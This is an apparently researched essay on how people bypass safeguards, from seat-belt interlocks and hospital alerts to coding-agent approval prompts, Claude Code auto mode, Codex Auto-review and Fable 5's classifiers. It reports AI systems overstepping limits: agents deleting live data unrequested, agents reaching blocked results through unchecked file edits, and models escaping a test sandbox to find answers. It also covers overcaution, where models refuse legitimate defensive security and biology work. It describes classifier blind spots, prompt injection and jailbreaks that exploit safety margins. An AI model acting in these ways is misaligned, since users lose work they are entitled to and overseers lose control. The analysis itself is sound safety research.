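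Koppel and colleagues wanted hospitals to make the official procedure easier than the workaround, and doubted that repeating the rules would help. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines, and changes to software and policies reduced several workarounds. Scanning remained difficult elsewhere. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines and saw departures from policy in more than half of the observations.

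### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software interrupts doctors when two drugs could interact badly. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of the 7,098 warnings they received in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

Doctors may still have followed much of the advice they overrode. Their most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, they followed the advice in three fifths of overrides and bypassed about 37% of all the advice, not 92%. But doctors in a hurry may have picked whichever reason closed the window.

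Frequent false alarms can lead people to override warnings out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* describes how doctors with this habit also overlook accurate warnings. Users of coding agents can develop a similar approval fatigue.

Doctors pay more attention when warnings are specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers, issued for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings, including 60% of those for patients with an earlier prescription for such a drug on record and 4% of the rest. This difference suggests that doctors weren't simply overriding the warnings out of habit.

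Hospitals can also interrupt doctors less often. Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two American hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One interrupted doctors with a warning for every interaction. The other displayed warnings about minor interactions without interrupting and did not let doctors override warnings about the most dangerous. Doctors accepted 29% of warnings at the second hospital and 10% at the first. The study did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

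A warning that is very hard to override can endanger patients. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of a warning that made it nearly impossible for doctors to combine the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these warnings, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers nevertheless stopped the trial early, because the warning had delayed treatment for four patients.

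### Drivers who have to keep watching

Partly automated cars can steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Many of these cars check this by sensing whether the driver's hands are moving the steering wheel. Some drivers bought devices that imitate a hand on the wheel, and in 2018 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered the seller of one, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop marketing it.

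In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the controls on its Autopilot system might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and further checks. Four months later, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The agency noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

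Drivers can also satisfy the monitor without paying more attention to the road. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla for about a month and covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. With practice, they responded faster, and fewer reminders escalated into stronger warnings. But they also looked away or did something else sooner after each reminder stopped. Fourteen drivers of one model can't represent all drivers, but the study shows why a developer shouldn't treat a quick response to a prompt as proof of attention.

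### How far the comparison with AI goes

In all these settings, people bypassed safeguards that obstructed ordinary work or seemed pointless at the time. Many of the remedies were specific and mundane, such as a set-up mode, a new battery or a warning that appears only for the patients it concerns. An AI developer could look for similar remedies by finding out which legitimate tasks a safeguard prevents before trying to make it harder to bypass.

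The interlock and the scanners also did considerable good even while many people bypassed them. So a high bypass rate isn't enough reason to abandon a safeguard unless a less intrusive one would protect more people. The eight-second chime annoyed far fewer drivers than the interlock but protected almost no one.

These cases are a weaker guide to safeguards against deliberate misuse, because drivers who disconnected seat-belt interlocks weren't trying to hurt strangers. Drivers and machine operators who bypass a protection are also often the first to be injured. Hospitals are a closer match for safeguards that protect strangers, such as biology classifiers, because a nurse's or doctor's mistake harms the patient. But nurses and doctors meet their patients and have professional duties towards them.

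People who use AI can also switch products more easily. Someone whose request a chatbot refuses can often paste it into another one within seconds. A driver who hated the interlock could keep an older car, and a machine operator could spend 12 minutes disabling a guard, but neither could switch to an equivalent product in the middle of a task. AI safeguards are harder to enforce too. The police can see an unbelted driver through a windscreen, and an inspector can find a disabled guard, but nobody inspects an open-weight model on a home computer.

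AI providers can change a safeguard for all their users overnight and compare what users do before and after. This gives them one advantage over the carmakers of 1974, who had no practical way to fix an interlock once its owner had cut the wire.

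## Do approval prompts make coding agents safe?

In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a default for Claude Code in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions, so users no longer have to approve each one. Anthropic argued that the classifier would stop more dangerous actions than users did, because many users approved prompts out of habit. The evidence for this is fairly good when people face long runs of prompts about routine commands, but much weaker when a careful person reviews a few important prompts.

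### Four ways to run the agent

In Manual mode, Claude Code can read a project's files freely but shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

A user who wants fewer interruptions has three main alternatives to approval prompts. One is a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Commands can run inside it without approval because the damage they can do is limited. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, since the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

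Bypass mode removes almost all the prompts without replacing them. Anthropic recommends it only inside containers and virtual machines, which keep the agent away from the user's real files. Claude Code still obeys rules that forbid particular actions, and it still asks before deleting certain critical folders unless the user turns that prompt off too.

Auto mode relies on a classifier instead of approval prompts. Anthropic released it as a preview in March 2026, mainly for people who would otherwise have skipped the prompts altogether.

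### What the approval rates show

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. But when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. Anthropic concluded that many people were approving individual commands by reflex.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless actions, a user who reads every word should approve 97 of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approves around 99% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. The reviewer is a model and doesn't get bored, so such a high rate probably means that most requests were mundane. Approval rates have the same weakness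 as the override rates for hospital drug warnings, which didn't show whether the doctor had taken the advice.

The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because someone who rejects a plan may prefer another approach, whereas someone answering a permission prompt usually decides only whether an action is acceptable. But it suggests that users will push back when they have something they can judge, and many permission prompts give them very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command. In one case from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a routine-looking prompt named a set-up script but didn't show what the script would do.

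Developers who have more to look at may pay more attention. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected an agent's code changes line by line were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. But careful developers may be more likely to inspect changes in the first place, so the survey can't show that a better display would make others more careful.

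Anthropic's figures on settings are better evidence that people avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had removed most of the protection. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half of that group had done so, or roughly a quarter of all users.

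A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Some of the sessions that started in bypass mode presumably ran in isolated containers, as Anthropic recommends, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

These numbers don't measure attention directly, since people may think hard before writing a rule or read a command before clicking "yes". Developers' own accounts suggest that attention varies a lot. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 22% refused to give blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

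### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

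The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have stopped only 6 more commands, 943 instead of 937. If the testers and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They probably caught fewer because some of the commands looked harmless to both.

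The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. That 5% is close to the 3% of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users reject, so by then the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic paid for it and published it to justify a change that also makes its product more convenient. The testers had no stake in the code, and people who know an environment is artificial have little reason to worry about destroying it. An engineer with access to a real customer database might read the prompts more carefully.

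Each tester also faced only one planted command, so the study can't show how any one person's attention changed. The fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, and a tester who rejected every command would have had a perfect score.

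People did much better in a shorter, independent experiment by Salerno and colleagues, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which exceeded the agent's permissions. Those who had to approve every action by hand stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Participants had little time to tire over 18 actions, and a large share of the actions were overreaching, so they had good reason to stay alert.

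Automatic review didn't help in that experiment. Participants in another group had a simulated automatic reviewer but still made the final decision on the overreaching actions it flagged for them. They approved 46% of these, compared with 40% in the manual group. Auto mode, by contrast, blocks a risky action first and usually involves the user only if the agent can't find another way.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues note that these participants mostly chose "ask me" as the rule, so they still had to make the decisions during the session. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. This rate isn't directly comparable with the other two because the rules had already filtered those actions. But in the initial sample of 94 people, this group also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than the manual group.

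Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from real work in May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis, and had a model grade the harm in each. Claude Code took an action as serious as deleting rows from a live database, without the user explicitly requesting it, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

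The percentages come from flagged sessions, so they don't apply to ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode. If people kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, as Anthropic advised, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both safeguards worked equally well.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode doesn't send everything to the classifier. An action goes through these steps:

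1. **Allow-list.** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, like those that allow any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. They apply again when the user leaves auto mode.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without a check, on the grounds that version control, which records every change to the code, lets the user review the edits later.
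3. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to the classifier. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. **Slower check.** If the filter flags an action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
5. **Denial returned to the agent.** The agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around it.
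6. **Return to the human.** After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running as an unattended script, it stops.

The classifier judges whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it prepared to delete branches of code on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer and the deletion would be hard to undo.

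The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Leaving out files and web pages protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A separate detector scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier also caught fewer overreaching actions when it received the full record.

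Auto mode blocks some actions even when the user explicitly requests them. Anthropic calls these blocks hard denials, and they cover actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

Hard denials still depend on the classifier correctly identifying what an action does. A company that wants certainty can set a fixed rule in its central settings. Anthropic says this rule blocks the action before it reaches the classifier, and that developers can't override it. Developers can still add their own exceptions to an organisation's softer block rules.

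### Two blocks instead of forty-two

The slower check, which cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% across 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, determines whether people can work with auto mode at all. For an agent that takes 500 harmless actions, the difference is large:

| | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 500 | About 42 | 2 |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

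With 42 false alarms in one session, the agent would reach the limit of 20 denials before the session was half over, and the user would have to approve prompts again. With two false alarms, the agent would usually find another way to proceed, and the user might not notice.

Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in exchange for fewer false alarms. How good this tradeoff is depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose they make up 1 action in 1,000. In 100,000 actions, the slower check would then prevent about 8,100 false alarms but let through about 10 more of the 100 dangerous actions, or about 800 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Those 800 interruptions might still be worthwhile if they would have stopped an action that wipes a customer database.

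The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the employee wanted. The classifier missed about 9 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried made the classifier worse in other ways.

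### What a careful reviewer loses

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The testers' 13.6% is an average, so it is a poor guide to how such a person performs. If an engineer catches 95% of dangerous actions when reading the prompts properly, switching to auto mode, which misses 17%, would more than triple the number that get through. But by the net protection formula, prompts protect the engineer better only if they are read properly more than about 87% of the time, since 0.87 × 0.95 is roughly 0.83. That is quite possible with five prompts a day, but few people are likely to manage it with hundreds.

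Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some of its customers do. According to Anthropic, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode and checks the agent's commands by hand when it works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own coding but turns it off when the agent comments on colleagues' code in his name.

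These engineers have to recognise in advance that a session is risky. Some of the errors that worry Anthropic happen because the agent mistakes a shared system for a test copy. The user may have assumed the same thing and had no reason to switch modes.

People who stop seeing prompts may also lose track of what their agents do. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions. For many of the others, a permission prompt may be the only time they see a command before it takes effect, even if they just glance at it.

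### Depending on a classifier

A blind spot in a classifier exists in every session that relies on it, while a tired user's approval of a bad command affects that user's project. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, looked for blind spots in auto mode soon after its release. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

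More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the command an agent needed was unavailable, it often achieved the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Even among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and Anthropic used real ones. They also tested the April version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether the destination of an upload is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The study still shows that a user who gives vague instructions gets much less protection than the headline figures imply. It also weakens the case for leaving project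 edits unchecked, because version control can restore an old file but can't undo what the edit did to a live system.

Outside tests commissioned by Anthropic gave better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

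Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because the latest Claude models resisted almost all of these attacks without the classifier. In bypass mode, attacks on them succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

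Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about AI security, accepted in August 2026 that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubted that any version could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package. He prefers to run agents in a sandbox that keeps them from accessing data or tools that could cause harm.

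### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

Codex combines a sandbox with an automatic reviewer. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a standard profile that lets the agent change files in the project folder and read most other files on the computer, but blocks network access. The agent needs approval only for actions outside those limits, and in Auto-review mode a second agent answers these requests in place of the user.

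OpenAI introduced Auto-review in April 2026 after seeing the same workarounds that Anthropic had seen. Some users gave Codex full access to their computers, while others approved commands they didn't understand. A sizeable minority of people at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Under manual approval, it would have stopped to ask 720 times.

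The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier, including the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands. This helps it trace the source of a file name or job number, but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. It blocked 90.3% of overreaching actions in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI generated those cases artificially, so the result isn't comparable with Anthropic's, whose classifier caught 83% of 52 real overreaching actions.

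OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex stops after the reviewer refuses 3 actions in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer takes the approval into account, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. This exemption is far narrower than a rule that allows all Python programs.

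OpenAI also advises users whose reviewer handles too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding a folder that the agent often needs. Making the reviewer more permissive would weaken it for every request.

Codex did worse than Claude Code in the Trajectory Labs tests. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.8% of the time in Auto-review mode and 19% of the time with full access and no reviewer. The tests therefore give clearer evidence that safeguards help Codex than that auto mode helps Claude Code. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole drop. Anthropic paid for the tests, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

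Codex's reviewer checks only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, and Anthropic's classifier does not check edits inside the project, so both can miss a harmful edit to a project file. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that inserts malicious code into a tool stored in the project folder. Neither the sandbox nor the reviewer would stop that edit, and the user's text editor might later run the tool outside the sandbox.

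### Where people still give approval

Automatic review has since become the normal way to use Claude Code. In late October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other apps on three subscription plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended scripts, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and sessions configured for American health data still started in Manual mode.

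Anthropic has also begun to automate approval of finished code. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that the service, released in a test version in November 2026, can approve routine changes under a policy the customer's team writes, and refers riskier ones to a person. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security flaws, and advises most customers to let it observe for a while before relying on its approval.

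The Claude Code team already does something similar. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of an Anthropic post from October, describes a classifier that sorts each proposed change by risk. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval once they pass the automatic checks. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need approval from two. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%.

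The team changed several things at once, including its automatic tests and the models that write its code, so the fall in reversals doesn't prove that reducing human approvals was harmless. But the team monitors reversals and incidents alongside the time people spend on reviews. If reversals and incidents rise, it concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it.

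## What do users do when a model blocks legitimate work?

When a classifier blocks one of a coding agent's actions, the agent usually tries another approach, and the user may never notice. When a classifier blocks the user's own request, the user has to reword it, accept help from a weaker model, do the work by hand or go elsewhere. Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because Anthropic released it with classifiers it knew would block a lot of harmless work, then revised them several times over the next few months.

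### Why Anthropic blocked harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Only a small group of vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. A flagged request went to Opus 4.8, at the time Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason unless they had set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

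In cybersecurity, Anthropic wanted to block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). It also wanted to block ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic added the safety margin on top of these, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin catches more harmful requests and also limits what an attacker gains from a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only one particular behaviour. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, ambiguous requests start at 50, and a jailbreak makes any request look 25 points safer than it is. If blocking begins at 50, the jailbreak lets through every request that would normally score below 75, including many ambiguous ones. If blocking begins at 20, it lets through only requests that would normally score below 45, which are probably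 all harmless.

The margin gives much less protection against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found one for Fable 5, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one in a short test before the launch.

Anthropic also wanted people in other fields to start using Fable 5 sooner, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Making a classifier precise takes repeated rounds of training and testing, and Anthropic said that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become rarer as testing continued.

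### How often the classifiers triggered

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, justified or not, so the share of sessions with a false positive can't be higher.

A far smaller figure, about 0.03% of traffic, refers only to limits on help with building frontier AI models. Anthropic at first applied these limits without telling users. The blogger TheZvi quotes the figure in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* from the original version of the system card.

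An independent test in the week of the launch produced a far larger figure. *Fable5 classifier FPR* put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects, and the classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

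The 5% and the 36% are compatible. The test deliberately included subjects close to the ones Anthropic was guarding, which probably make up a small part of ordinary use. Also, the 5% is a share of sessions, while the 36% is a share of questions. If a session contained 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that about 1 request in 390 triggered one.

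An average also hides differences between users. If 3% of all sessions concern biology and every one of them triggers a fallback, the overall rate can still be below 5%, even though biologists run into the classifier every time they use the model for biology.

The complaints came mainly from the two fields the safeguards cover. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity researcher, found that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on detecting and investigating break-ins to Opus 4.8. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complaining that the classifier flagged the word "cancer". By contrast,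 TheZvi, who writes about AI in general, had rarely encountered the classifiers.

Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 makes little difference to a pupil with a biology question, because Opus 4.8 can answer it. But a specialist who chose Fable 5 for its extra ability loses that ability.

### Stricter in July, looser in August

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded to the Amazon researchers' bypass with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which stopped the Amazon technique but caused more false positives in routine coding.

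By Anthropic's own account, the technique reached only into the safety margin. In one case it also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. The stricter classifier therefore kept very little from attackers. But it was part of the work with the government that ended the suspension, and most users were better off with a stricter Fable 5 than without the model.

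Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flagged. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark than it had in June. This is a second-hand report of a single test, so it is at most a hint of how much the safeguards reduced the model's usefulness.

Anthropic revised its biology safeguards on 7 August. The biology classifier learns what to block and what to allow from a set of written rules, which Anthropic calls its constitution. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be used for good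 or harm.

In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could help far more often with lab results, symptoms, schoolwork and many clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to another model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

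The change would reduce 100 biology fallbacks to about 15. If the new classifier misses few dangerous requests, most of the other 85 concerned questions that Anthropic regards as safe to answer. But Anthropic published no false negative rate for either version, and "generally" catching dangerous requests could mean catching 99% or 90% of them, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier is only more precise or also lets through more dangerous requests.

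### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and their rivals

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. The model's *System Card* (2026) says that Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking, but that its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate model then examines the flagged conversation, and whether it is blocked depends on both results.

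Anthropic also changed what it wanted to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but still blocks such searches in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This rule depends on the material a user submits, which is harder to fake than a statement of good intentions. Attackers can still search open-source software for vulnerabilities, because anyone can download its source code.

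Anthropic published evidence on false negatives for cybersecurity but not for biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in the cybersecurity test. The result is weaker evidence that they would catch requests attackers have disguised in new ways.

With Fable 5.2, released in November, flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* doesn't report how often this happens, but its test results suggest that the safeguards reduce performance little on most other work. On a benchmark of command-line scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, its counterpart with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. On FrontierCode 2.0, a difficult coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% with its safeguards on, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%.

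Security specialists are worse off unless a verification programme gives them looser limits. In June, flagged requests went to Anthropic's second-best model. In November, they still went to that model, although Anthropic had since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A fallback can therefore leave users further behind the best available model even if the classifier triggers no more often.

Free alternatives also appear to have caught up with that fallback model, Opus 4.8. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, cites a report that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as Opus 4.8. If so, a security specialist whose request Fable 5.2 flags may get no more help from Anthropic's fallback than from a model anyone can download.

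### The responders who couldn't analyse an attack

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found intruders in its systems in July 2026. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). From there, an AI agent collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

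Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis meant submitting many real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, which they ran on their own computers, and reconstructed the attack in hours. They said this would usually take days.

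The move also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders can't use tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that might flag their account in the middle of an attack. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company didn't name the commercial models it had tried, so the incident isn't evidence about Fable 5 in particular.

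Hugging Face did not know at the time that OpenAI's own models were behind the attack. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, explains that OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could turn vulnerabilities into working exploits, and had removed the filters that would normally stop them. The models broke out of their isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's network, apparently to find the answers to the test. The models that the defenders first tried had safeguards that stopped them from investigating this attack by models with no safeguards against hacking.

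Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, had a similar experience in less urgent circumstances. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes how his team asked two coding agents, Claude Code running Fable 5 and Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, the team's own open-source software. One agent stopped early, and the other proposed continuing with a less capable model. The team turned down the weaker model and completed the review with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

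Ng also had a stake in the story. He had released OpenWorker the week before, used it to run the open models, and was campaigning against restrictions on them. But his account shows that offering a fallback doesn't always keep users from leaving, and that switching from one leading American provider to another may not help.

The rules for Fable 5.1 would in principle allow the review that Ng's team wanted, because it concerned source code. But a team that has already moved to an open-weight model may never notice the improvement, like programmers who have switched off an agent's prompts.

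### How often models refuse defensive work

Other security professionals have made similar complaints. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* says that safeguards meant to stop malicious hackers were hindering both network defenders and researchers who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses. When a model refuses, analysts often go back to doing the work by hand instead of switching models, according to *The safety penalty* from Cisco's security research group, Talos. This takes time they don't have during an attack.

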